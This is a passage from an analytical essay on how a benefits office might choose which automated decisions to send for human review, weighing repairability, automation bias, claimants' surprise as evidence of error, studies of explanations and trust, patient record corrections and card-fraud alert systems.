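The result supports repairability more than impact. In another comparison, Park and colleagues kept the same risk score and added the other factors one at a time. Risk alone left 0.767 of the errors unrepaired. Multiplying by repairability cut this to 0.600, but adding impact raised it to 0.667. In the main test, when they weighted the missed errors by seriousness, the review-value list did worse than the risk list, at 0.668 against 0.549. The most serious errors were hard to repair, so many of them fell below the cutoff. A smaller trial with 200 answers, in which a language model estimated the risk, supported impact more. The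 full score left less of the serious harm unreviewed than risk alone did, 0.643 against 0.688.

Because the errors were artificial, the experiment cannot show how much harm the score would prevent in a real office. The researchers knew the type of each error and which corrections counted as repairs, but nobody labels the errors in a benefits office's files. No human reviewer took part, and the impact numbers describe types of error rather than anything that happened to a person. The advantage also depends on the weights, and it disappeared when the researchers raised the two components of repairability by 0.2.

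Half the answers were wrong, compared with 4% of decisions in the invented batch, but this difference may matter less than it appears. When Park and colleagues reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, the two lists still missed almost the same number of errors. The review-value list also still left fewer unrepaired, 0.551 compared with 0.632 for the other list.

A benefits office can choose cases better if it considers repairability as well as impact. A reviewer might clear up the woman's case with one call to the employer. A dispute over whether two people live together as a couple could take weeks and still remain unresolved. If both cases involve a stopped payment and the same chance of error, the office can help more people by starting with cases like hers. But this could leave people with complicated lives always at the bottom of the list.

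### Reviewers who wave cases through

A broad category can bring reviewers far more cases than they can check properly. Suppose a proper check takes half an hour, so a budget of 500 reviews is 250 hours of work. If a law requires a person to approve all 2,000 stopped payments and the office hires no extra reviewers, each case gets seven and a half minutes. If the hurried reviewers catch fewer than a quarter of the errors, claimants would be better off if reviewers properly checked 500 of the stopped payments, chosen at random.

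Something like this happened in Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS, heavy workloads, too little training and unclear guidance made this difficult, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes.

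More time would not solve the whole problem, because people tend to defer to automated systems (automation bias). In one experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their experience. The EDPS also warns that attention declines when errors are rare. If 100 of 2,000 stopped payments were errors, a reviewer would on average see 19 correct decisions for each wrong one.

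Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues more broadly against relying on human reviewers. Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches. An organisation may be able to escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. When American judges departed from algorithmic advice, it was often to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations, a common remedy, can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

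Green's second objection is that ineffective review can be worse than none, because it makes a bad system look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. On this view, an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction.

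Some of the evidence that reviewers defer to AI is weak because high approval rates can also result from careful review. The EDPS reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that the figure may reflect trust in the tool, but good reviewers would produce a similar figure if the tool were usually right. In the invented batch, 96% of decisions are correct, so a perfect reviewer with a random sample would approve about 96% of them, only four points fewer than a reviewer who approved everything without opening a file. The gap widens as the yield rises. If a trigger sent reviewers a list in which a quarter of the decisions were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve only 75%, and a reviewer who approved everything would be easy to spot.

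A more direct test is to plant cases with known answers. Software for X-ray security screening already does this by adding images of fake threats at unpredictable moments and immediately showing the screener whether she caught them. A benefits office could mix a few decisions it knows are wrong into each reviewer's pile. This would measure how many errors reviewers catch, and perhaps keep them alert.

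Reviewers can also do better than they do in the average study. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can also help. The EDPS suggests having two reviewers assess a case independently, though the same staff could then check only half as many cases. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

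Defenders of impact-based review can also question the budget. If 5% of 2,000 stopped payments were stopped wrongly, checking all 2,000 properly costs $40,000 and prevents $100,000 of harm. An office that can afford only 500 checks should hire more reviewers or stop fewer payments, as HMRC did when it capped its new cases. A legal duty to review every stopped payment could force the office to do one or the other. But Green's evidence suggests that the duty would also have to cover the quality of the reviews. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it publish evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm, starting with experiments, and obtain public approval.

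When an office cannot review every decision, the EDPS recommends checking a representative sample, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also recommends collecting feedback from affected people through appeals, surveys and anonymous error reports, mainly to find patterns and improve the system.

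## The case for checking decisions the affected person would not expect

The woman with the namesake knows when she opens her letter that the office has made a mistake, because she has not started a job. A reviewer who saw only her file might well miss it. The argument for an expectation-based trigger is that her surprise is evidence about the decision that the office cannot get any other way.

### What the affected person knows

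A claimant knows where she lives, whom she lives with and whether she has a job, while the office has only records of these things. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) explain in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that a lender's records can be wrong because an applicant has changed jobs, a credit history contains duplicate entries, or a public record belongs to someone else with the same name. They add that applicants often can't see these errors, because they know only the data they entered themselves. But even without seeing a false record, a person can notice its effect when a decision makes no sense to her.

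The next step in the argument is that decisions that clash with private facts are more likely to be wrong. A claimant forms an expectation from what she knows about her life and what she believes about the rules. If the decision doesn't match, either the office has made a mistake or she has. Many of the mistakes will be hers, but the argument only requires that wrong decisions be more common among the mismatches than among decisions in general.

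Finally, this evidence is partly independent of the software's confidence, because the woman's expectation doesn't depend on the payroll file as the software's confidence does. Surprise could expose other confident errors too. The mistyped age limit, for example, would surprise parents who know the rule and have an 18-year-old. A person may also know that he is an exception to a pattern. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a vegan named Yaojun. A hospital's model rates him at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him.

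The two triggers are only partly independent because a complicated household can confuse both the software and the claimant. A claimant who thought an outcome about as likely as not won't be surprised by it. An expectation-based trigger may therefore work best on cases that look simple and least well on the difficult cases that a confidence-based trigger finds.

People also don't always know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who can't say which change in his habits might be causing his headaches, although nobody knows his habits better. To challenge the prediction, Yaojun would have to know how diet, iron and thalassemia are connected. He would need to know less if review depended only on whether he expected the result. But if he doesn't realise that his condition matters, the result may not surprise him.

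Some surprise comes from rules of thumb, such as the belief that similar people should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender can have good reason to refuse a 17-year-old and accept an almost identical applicant of 18. They also prove that a conflict between an explanation of a model and a rule of thumb, even a correct one, shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the person's case. The model may still be right about that person. By the same reasoning, a claimant who writes "my neighbour gets this benefit" gives the office a weaker reason for review than one who writes "I have never worked for that company".

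### Bayes' rule on the batch

Bayes' rule shows how much surprise should change the estimated chance of error. Suppose that 60% of the wrong decisions in the invented batch surprise the affected person, and 10% of the right ones do:

| Decisions | Number | People surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 240 |
| Right | 9,600 | 960 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 |

Of the 1,200 decisions that surprise the affected person, 240 (20%) are wrong, compared with 4% of all decisions in the batch. The office can review only 500 decisions. If it picks them at random from the surprising ones, it will find 100 errors on average, five times as many as if it picked from the whole batch. The other 160 wrong decisions surprise nobody, so this trigger would miss them even if the office could review every surprising decision.

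The same calculation is easier to reuse in the form of odds:

odds of error after surprise = odds before × (share of wrong decisions that surprise / share of right decisions that surprise)

If 400 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, the odds of error are 1 to 24 before anyone reports surprise. If people report surprise at 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of correct ones, a report of surprise multiplies those odds by 6. The odds become 6 to 24, which means that one in five of the decisions reported as surprising is wrong.

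Everything turns on those two shares, and both are invented here. Changing them has these effects:

| Wrong decisions that surprise | Right decisions that surprise | People surprised | Yield | Errors found in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 1,200 | 20% | 100 |
| 90% | 10% | 1,320 | 27% | 136 |
| 60% | 5% | 720 | 33% | 167 |
| 60% | 30% | 3,120 | 8% | 38 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 4% | 20 |

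Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so reviewers spend much of their time on right decisions that surprised people. Halving the share of right decisions that surprise people would catch more errors than raising the share of wrong ones that do from 60% to 90%. Even if every wrong decision surprised someone, 500 reviews would find only 147 errors if 10% of right decisions were surprising too. An office that wants to use this trigger should therefore begin by writing clearer letters and announcing rule changes.

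Surprise can also be combined with the software's confidence in a single case. The woman's decision had a 2% chance of being wrong, or odds of 1 to 49. If surprise is six times as common among wrong decisions as among right ones at that level of confidence too, her surprise raises the odds to 6 to 49, a chance of about 11%. A wrongly stopped payment costs $1,000, so the expected cost of an error rises from $20, which only equals the cost of a review, to about $109. For an error costing $100, the expected cost would rise to about $11, still less than the $20 review. If people were surprised mainly by decisions in which the software already had low confidence, the multiplier would be smaller than six and the trigger would add little.

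### Being able to plan

Another argument for the trigger is based on fairness, and it would hold even if surprise were no guide to errors. A family signs a lease and buys a school uniform because it expects to receive its benefit. If the payment stops without warning, those bills are still due. Huang and Grote discuss a 2020 paper by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who argue that people can plan their lives only if society is organised in a way that is regular, understandable and open to correction. When someone suffers an unexpected loss, either she has misunderstood the rules or the office has let her down. She needs to know which before she can plan again, so the office owes her a reason.

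On this view, the office owes something to the 960 people whom a correct decision surprised, even though reviewing their cases would be wasted effort if the only aim were to find errors. But it may not owe them a review. A clear letter could explain the decision for much less than $20, and earlier notice would help more than a letter or a review. The office needs a reviewer when it can't give a reason or the claimant disputes the one it gives. Fairness is therefore a stronger reason to explain surprising decisions than to review them. Fairness also can't depend on surprise alone, because the man with three wrongful refusals would then get nothing.

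### Seeking a better outcome and disputing a decision

Philosophers and computer scientists distinguish two things a refused person might want, recourse and contestability. Recourse means learning how to get a better decision next time. In Huang and Grote's example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have earned her an interview, so she can look for one. Contestability means being able to challenge the decision already made. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly say that a person seeking recourse accepts the decision as valid, while a person contesting it starts by presuming it may be wrong. Recourse doesn't help the woman with the namesake, because it would require her to leave a job she doesn't have.

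Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes demanding that it be reviewed or corrected. They distinguish the evidence needed to overturn a decision from the weaker evidence needed to start a review. In their account, contestability requires only the weaker kind, which is evidence of "a serious possibility of error".

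This lower standard suits an expectation-based trigger. Surprise alone could hardly justify reversing a decision, but it might justify half an hour of a reviewer's time. Huang and Grote leave the amount of evidence required to the law or practice in question, and a 20% chance that a family has wrongly lost its income seems serious enough to justify a review. But they also want the evidence to be compelling, and "I didn't expect this" may not qualify on its own. The 20% applies to surprised people as a group, and this claimant has said nothing about her own case that a reviewer could check. "I have never worked for that company" would meet the standard more easily. An office could accept both kinds of claim and first review those that include a checkable fact.

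Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence suitable for overturning a decision. The first is incorrect data, if correcting it would change the result. The second is relevant evidence that the system never considered, such as the drafts and handwritten notes of a student accused of cheating. The affected person can often supply both kinds. The third is disagreement among equally well-supported models, which the organisation would have to look for itself.

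Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that considering additional evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker uses all the evidence optimally, because an optimal decision-maker can ignore a fact that doesn't help. Real reviewers can't always do that. A moving letter about a sick dog may influence a reviewer even though it has no bearing on eligibility. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that an organisation rarely has a model that can take in whatever new evidence a person sends. The person and the organisation usually end up negotiating.

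In Huang and Grote's account, the affected person has to detect the error. An expectation-based trigger would shift some of that work to the office, since she would report her surprise and a reviewer would look for the cause. She could still help much more if she saw the record. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but can't check it. Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In the 120 that had finished, people who got no access to evidence about the system won 1 of 11 cases, while those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly accounts for the association, so it doesn't show that access helps people win. Still, a letter that names the employer in the payroll file would let the woman answer in one sentence.

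### Explaining before reviewing

As noted earlier, researchers on explainable AI say surprise prompts people to want an explanation. In *EUCA*, 32 people without technical training described how they would use one. If the AI's estimate of a house price differed from their own, one participant wanted to see similar houses "to remake the judgment". Another, who was identifying birds, wanted to find out whether the AI was "completely unreliable" or just needed some improvement. Both treated the unexpected result as a reason to check, and the first accepted that the mistake might be their own.

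This suggests that an office could explain a surprising decision first and review it only if the person still finds it hard to believe. Suppose a good explanation satisfies half of the 960 people whose decisions were right and none of the 240 whose decisions were wrong. The list for review then shrinks from 1,200 people to 720, and reviewers who check 500 of those decisions would find about 167 errors, compared with about 100 without the explanations.

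Explanations can also satisfy people who have good reason to object. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* warns that an explanation can persuade people without improving their understanding, and that adding more material may only make a system seem more trustworthy. If the office's letters also led half of the 240 to drop their objections, the yield would return to 20%. The office would find the same 100 errors as before, and 120 people with good grounds for a challenge would have given up.

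### Four ways to find out

An office could ask people for a forecast before it decides, with a question such as "How likely is it that your payment will continue next month?" The outcome can't influence their answers, and the office can use the probabilities to rank cases by how surprising they are instead of picking 500 of the 1,200 at random. But all 10,000 people would have to answer, which at two minutes each would take 333 hours, more than the 250 hours that reviewers would spend on 500 cases. Many people have no forecast to give because they didn't know that a check was under way, and the question may frighten them.

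Another option is to send the affected person the decision as a proposal, with the facts behind it, and invite a reply. HMRC's second rollout, which gave a month's notice, worked roughly like this. Huang and Grote recommend a similar check for a bank that has refused a woman, Aisha, a mortgage because its record of her debts or income is wrong. They say the bank should ask her to confirm that the record is correct instead of explaining its model to her. They are too optimistic in saying this guarantees that any error will come to light, since people overlook mistakes on long forms and some never reply. The main drawback is delay. A month's notice in HMRC's first rollout would have meant another month of payments to the claimants who turned out to be ineligible.

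The easiest design to set up is to review decisions after people report being surprised by them, because the office already receives complaints and calls. It needs to add only a question that separates surprise from disappointment and a quick way to send the answers to a reviewer. However, this review starts only after the payment has stopped.

The remaining design predicts surprise from the person's record, so the office doesn't have to wait for a reply. A simple version would compare each decision with the person's previous ones, as a laboratory's delta check does with test results. It would flag the woman's case, because losing a benefit after three years of regular payments is probably a surprise. A more sophisticated model might do worse, because it could infer from the false payroll entry that she expected to lose the benefit. To train or test such a model, the office would need to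 ask some people whether they were surprised.

A prediction of surprise made from the office's record also lacks the private information that the argument began with. It can show that a decision is a sharp change, but only the woman can say that she has no new job. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reaches a compatible conclusion about explanations. It recommends that designers build systems that anticipate surprise, but accepts that it may be hard to judge by algorithm when an explanation is needed, and suggests letting users ask for one. A benefits office could combine prediction with people's own responses by predicting whom a decision will surprise and sending those people a proposal first.

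### Guidelines for AI models

Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking trips or editing files, also have to decide when the agents should stop and ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires the model and the user to agree on the scope of a task, including when the model must pause for clarification or approval. Within that scope, the model should minimise "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm from actions that the user might not have intended to allow. For example, a model asked to clean up an inbox should show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them, and offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI also warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may start approving everything out of habit.

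OpenAI's guidance considers both whether an act is expected and what impact it has, so an unexpected but harmless act would not necessarily call for a pause. This describes the rules as of October 2025; according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI revised its guidance on side effects in October 2026.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, gives first priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, for instance when an authorised person tells the model to stop an action. A duty to accept a pause that a person orders is different from a duty to pause before doing something unexpected.

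OpenAI's rule about bad surprises mainly protects the user who sets the task. If a benefits office used an OpenAI model to process claims, the office would be the user, and stopping the woman's payment would surprise nobody there, though OpenAI also tells its models to prefer methods that cause little disruption to non-users. Askell and Carlsmith likewise distinguish the people Claude acts for from third parties whose interests it should consider, and a claimant would usually be a third party.

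## Does surprise point to mistakes? Evidence from experiments

In the invented batch, 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones surprised the affected person. The real shares could be much closer together, because bad news may surprise people whether or not the decision is wrong. If so, asking people about surprise would mostly produce a list of refusals and stopped payments, which the office can already make from its own files.

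An ideal experiment would give people correct and incorrect decisions about themselves, some welcome and some unwelcome, and ask which ones they had expected. Each available study does only part of this.

### Wrong scores for job applicants

The most direct evidence that errors surprise people comes from an experiment on hiring. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of the applicant's suitability, from 0% to 100%. Three of the estimates were accurate, judged against earlier ratings by six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low. After rating each applicant, participants said whether the algorithm's estimate was what they had expected.

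On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most unexpected, accurate estimates averaged 2.74 and wrong ones 3.36. Participants' own ratings also differed more from the wrong estimates, by an average of 26.9 points, compared with 14.7 points for the accurate ones.

Violated expectations seem to explain why the wrong estimates reduced trust. Participants' trust in the algorithm was 0.44 points higher, on a five-point scale, when its estimates were accurate, and this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unexpected each estimate was. Participants also departed from wrong estimates by 12.3 points more than from accurate ones, and unexpectedness explained 5.3 of those points. But participants answered the questions about expectation and trust together, just after giving their own ratings, so the answers may have influenced each other. Hunsicker and colleagues had also preregistered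 a different model, and gave expectations this central role only afterwards.

The averages don't give the two shares that Bayes' rule needs, but they allow a rough estimate if participants' average answers followed a bell curve with the spread that Hunsicker and colleagues report. About 68% of participants would then have found the wrong estimates more unexpected than expected, compared with about 34% for the accurate ones. At those rates, surprise would double the odds of error, whereas it multiplied them by six in the invented batch. If the office reviewed 500 surprising decisions from that batch, it would find about 38 errors, compared with 20 if it chose decisions at random and 100 under the invented shares.

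Even this result may be too optimistic for small errors. The researchers first tested 16 people with estimates that were 20%, 30% and 40% too low, and chose 40% based on how unexpected people found them. An estimate 10% too low might have surprised hardly anyone.

The participants were also evaluators, not applicants, so they could compare the estimate with a CV, much as a reviewer compares a decision with a file. An applicant knows things that her CV leaves out, but she may not know how the employer weighs a grade, and she may think more highly of herself than six graduate students would. And because every wrong estimate was too low, the experiment can't show whether an estimate that was 40% too high would have seemed odd to anyone.

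Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the estimate. The charts for the wrong estimates were skewed too, which was meant to reveal the error. One showed the final grade counting heavily against an applicant whose CV listed an above-average grade. But participants who saw the charts found the wrong estimates no more unexpected than participants without charts did, and they stayed closer to those estimates. They also felt they understood the algorithm better. This supports the warning that explanations can persuade people to drop well-founded objections.

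The wording and timing of the question may also matter. After each set of three applicants, participants rated the algorithm's general accuracy, and the average ratings were close: 2.72 after the set with accurate estimates and 2.51 after the set with wrong ones. Their answers about each estimate distinguished the two sets much better. An office would probably learn more by asking a claimant about her own decision than by asking whether its software is reliable.

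### Grades and dating matches

Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), ran an early field experiment on people whom a system had judged. In an online course, 103 learners each wrote an essay, graded it themselves and had other learners grade it. Software then adjusted the other learners' grades to allow for harsh or unreliable graders. Kizilcec treated a learner's expectations as violated if her own grade was more than two points above the final one. The learners answered questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and whether they trusted their peers, which Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6:

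| What the learner saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the software adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the adjustment and each peer's grade | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who saw only their grade, those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process much less than the others did. A short explanation of the adjustment removed this difference, but it returned when learners also saw the individual peer grades.

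The experiment measured trust and did not check whether any grade was wrong, so it gives neither of the two shares. It could have given both if an instructor had regraded the 103 essays. Some of the grades were probably wrong. In earlier research that Kizilcec cites, only 66% of median peer grades came within 10% of an instructor's. Everyone in the group got the same explanation, so it presumably reassured learners with wrong grades as well as those with right ones.

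There are two more reasons for caution. A learner's grade for her own essay may reflect what she thinks it deserves rather than what she expects her peers to give it. And too few learners underestimated their grades for Kizilcec to study pleasant surprises, so we can't tell whether learners were reacting to surprise or to disappointment.

A dating experiment did include pleasant surprises. For *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026), researchers built a fake dating site and recruited 227 single people in the US. The site told them that it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then showed them two, five or ten. Detailed explanations of the algorithm increased trust among people who got two or ten matches, while brief ones worked better for people who got the expected five. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, people with ten matches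 also wanted to know the reason, although the researchers had thought they would be satisfied with their good luck.

This is evidence against the sceptic's view because it suggests that unexpected good news can make people ask questions too. A claimant who receives an unexplained extra $400 might therefore question it. But a result of two matches was no more mistaken than a result of ten, so the experiment can't show whether errors are more surprising than correct results.

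### An algorithm that rates feelings

People are unusually well placed to judge an algorithm's claims about how they feel. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) asked 41 people to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience while software rated the text from negative to positive. The researchers measured surprise as the gap between the software's rating and the writer's own.

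People who saw only the overall rating thought the software was less accurate when the gap was larger. The correlation was −0.90, where −1 is the strongest possible negative correlation. This result is nearly circular, because a writer who thinks her text is sad will call a cheerful rating inaccurate. But the writer is probably the best judge available, and some of the errors were clear. For example, one participant wrote "I was not thrilled", and the software treated "thrilled" as a very positive word.

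The other participants saw each word coloured according to its effect on the rating. In this group the correlation fell to −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero. Among people whose own ratings differed from the software's by similarly large amounts, those who had seen the colours thought the software more accurate than those who hadn't. As in the hiring experiment, seeing how the software worked made people more forgiving of its mistakes.

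People may also accept false results about themselves even when they get no explanation. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which users thought random outputs were moderately accurate, and another study in which users deferred to a program's conclusions about their personality, which it inferred from social media posts. If claimants trusted a computer's conclusions about their circumstances in the same way, a smaller share of wrong decisions would surprise them, though people are probably less sure of their personality than of whether they have a job.

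### Patients who read their notes

Many hospitals now let patients read what doctors write about them. Like a payroll record, a doctor's note contains claims that the person can compare with her own life, though it is not an automated decision. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those called it serious. Twenty-three of the mistakes that patients described as very serious involved notes about the wrong person. One patient reported that a transplant institute had mixed up her records with those of someone with the same name.

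Nobody checked these reports. *A patient feedback reporting tool for OpenNotes* (Bell, Gerard and Fossa, 2016) describes a smaller trial in which clinicians checked patients' reports. Patients of 41 doctors could use an online form to comment on their notes. OpenNotes, the project behind the trial, reports that 23% of those who sent comments raised a possible safety concern. Clinicians confirmed 64% of these concerns as definite or possible, and 57% of the cases led to a change in the record or the patient's care. But only 44% of patients read their notes, and one in 12 of those used the form, so 6,225 visits produced a few dozen confirmed concerns.

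Other studies found similar rates. HealthExec's *Patient feedback holds promise of better record accuracy* summarises research in which pharmacists responded positively to 68% of the changes patients requested to their medication lists. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a review of such studies, reports an approval rate of between about 50% and 80% for patients' requests.

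These figures look far better than the 20% yield in the invented batch, but they depend on how common errors are. Bell and colleagues say that at least half of electronic health records may contain an error. If so, a reviewer who opened a record at random would have about an even chance of picking one with a mistake. The patient may help mainly by pointing out which line to check.

Some claims are much easier to confirm than others. *Patient-initiated electronic health record amendment requests* (Hanauer, Preib and colleagues, 2014) examined 818 requests by patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and clinics to change their records. Clinicians approved about half of them, but they approved 35 of the 36 prompted by an online portal or a printed summary of a visit. The portal and summaries showed items such as medications, allergies and test results, but not the doctors' written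 notes. This supports first reviewing claims that involve a checkable fact. Some rejected requests may have identified real errors, because the clinicians responsible for a document decided whether it was wrong.

### Unwelcome but correct

Patients also object to true statements. Hanauer and colleagues judged that in 6.6% of the requests, the patient wanted valid information removed. Fourteen of these requests concerned drug-seeking behaviour, and clinicians refused 13. The low percentage suggests that most complaints are not about unwelcome truths, although patients had to fill in a form to make a request, which may have discouraged weak ones.

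In the survey that Bell and colleagues used, patients also answered a question about whether anything in a note had made them feel judged or offended, and their answers included many more objections of this kind. Fernández, Fossa and colleagues (2021), in *Words Matter*, sorted 2,034 of these comments by main theme. Only 466, or 23%, were mainly about a mistake. Another 194 were about descriptions of the patient as obese or overweight, and one of these patients conceded that the term was perhaps correct "according to some chart". In 44 comments, patients had come across a diagnosis that their doctor had never discussed with them. Those diagnoses may well have been correct, even though they surprised the patients.

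Asking whether a decision was fair would create a similar problem. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites earlier research in which people judged decisions to be fairer when the outcome favoured them. Kizilcec's learners fit this pattern, since the trust score that fell with a low grade included fairness. In a meta-analysis that the 2020 paper also cites, outcome favourability explained 24% of the variation in people's satisfaction with a task. The same analysis found that favourability and fairness are distinguishable, so people don't call every favourable result fair. But an office that used complaints of unfairness to trigger reviews would probably review too many correct refusals and too few overpayments. Asking what the claimant had expected is less open to this bias, though no experiment has compared the two questions on decisions known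 to be right or wrong.

### Measuring both shares

None of these studies measured how often people are surprised by wrong and by right automated decisions about them. Hunsicker and colleagues came closest, but they studied evaluators rather than the people affected. The studies of patients' reports mostly measured how many errors patients found, which alone cannot show how many went unnoticed. In *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients found errors, but privacy rules kept the researchers from learning how many errors the records contained. Reports also don't capture all the surprise that people feel. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, about 42% of patients who had found an error or omission did nothing about it.

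Clinical notes drafted by AI would make a good test, because researchers have begun to count the errors in them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes and made-up content in 11.5%. If the patients had read the same drafts and marked whatever they didn't expect, the researchers could have worked out the share of errors that patients marked and the share of marks that pointed to errors.

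A benefits office could run its own test by picking decisions at random, asking each claimant how likely she had thought the outcome was, and having staff decide every case again. It would need a large sample, because it can't deliberately send people wrong decisions to see who notices. With the invented error rate of 4%, 1,000 decisions would include about 40 wrong ones. If 24 of those 40 surprised the claimant, the true share of wrong decisions that surprise claimants would probably be between 45% and 75%. The same estimate for right decisions would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The reviews would cost $20,000, which is the review budget for two batches. Staff would have to decide each case before seeing the claimant's answer, since knowing that she was surprised could make them more inclined to find a mistake.

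## Does asking the affected person find what the model misses? Evidence from card fraud

Banks already use something close to an expectation-based trigger for card payments. Software approves a payment, and the cardholder later sees it on her statement or gets a message about it. If she never made the payment, the approval was wrong, so she disputes the payment and the bank investigates. Unlike the people who rated job applicants, she is checking a decision about herself, and she usually knows for certain whether it was right.

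### From the terminal to the phone call

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes five layers of control, modelled on the system of a company the researchers worked with. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Blocking rules then refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent. The real rules are secret, but one realistic example in the paper is to refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. These rules must run while the shopper waits, so they use only the details of the payment.

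The bank approves any payment that passes, then keeps checking it. Software adds information about the cardholder's habits, such as how much she usually spends and where she last shopped. Investigators write rules that use this information to score the risk. One rule might give a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent. A learned model then estimates the probability of fraud from all the information, and can detect patterns that no investigator has thought of. It can also flag a payment that would be ordinary for most people but odd for this cardholder. This is a crude form of predicted surprise. It is based on what she usually does, so it can't show whether she really bought a sofa this morning.

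Investigators, the last layer, phone the holders of the riskiest cards, ask whether the payments were theirs, and block the card if they weren't. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. The larger of their two datasets had about 55 million online payments over 296 days, or about 185,000 a day, so this limit is far tighter than the benefits office's 5%.

In these calls, the model selects which cardholders to ask, and the cardholder's answer decides the case. A dispute doesn't depend on the model, because the cardholder identifies the payment herself. Disputes can therefore reveal the model's confident errors, the frauds it scored as safe.

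### Alert precision

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measure a fraud model by its alert precision:

alert precision = frauds among the *k* alerts checked / *k*

Here *k* is the number of alerts that investigators can check in a day, so alert precision is the share of those alerts that are fraud. In tests on past payments, the best systems averaged about 0.77, although only about 0.2% of all payments were fraudulent. But several of the top alerts often came from one stolen card, which needs only one phone call. When each card was counted once, 37 to 39 of every 100 checks in the larger dataset found fraud.

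A bank's alerts can be precise and still miss most of the fraud. Even when the researchers raised the budget to 300 cards a day on the smaller dataset, the best system found no more than about 48% of the fraudulent cards on an average day. The bank would have depended on cardholders to notice the rest.

The calls also improved the model. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model only on what investigators had learned from checking 100 cards a day for 15 days. It found 32 fraudulent cards per 100 checks. Another model, trained on all the payments from eight days, found 25. Its data was a week older, because the bank has to wait for disputes, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, since an idealised model given the correct label for every payment in the past week still found only 30. Averaging the scores of the first two models raised the figure to 37. So the answers of about 1,500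 cardholders added information that more than a million other payments had not. A benefits office that asked claimants about doubtful decisions could use their answers in the same way to improve its software.

### Payments nobody disputes

A bank needs examples of genuine payments to train its model, and it can't phone everyone to collect them. So it labels a payment genuine if nobody disputes it within a set period, such as a month. This costs nothing and is usually right, since nearly all payments are genuine.

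But a cardholder who doesn't dispute a payment may have made it or may not have noticed it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues acknowledge that the undisputed payments include frauds that both the system and the cardholder missed. The known share of fraudulent payments is therefore a minimum. Each missed fraud enters the training data labeled as legitimate, which trains the model to treat similar payments as safe. If a later model flags a missed fraud in a test on past data, the test counts it as a false alarm.

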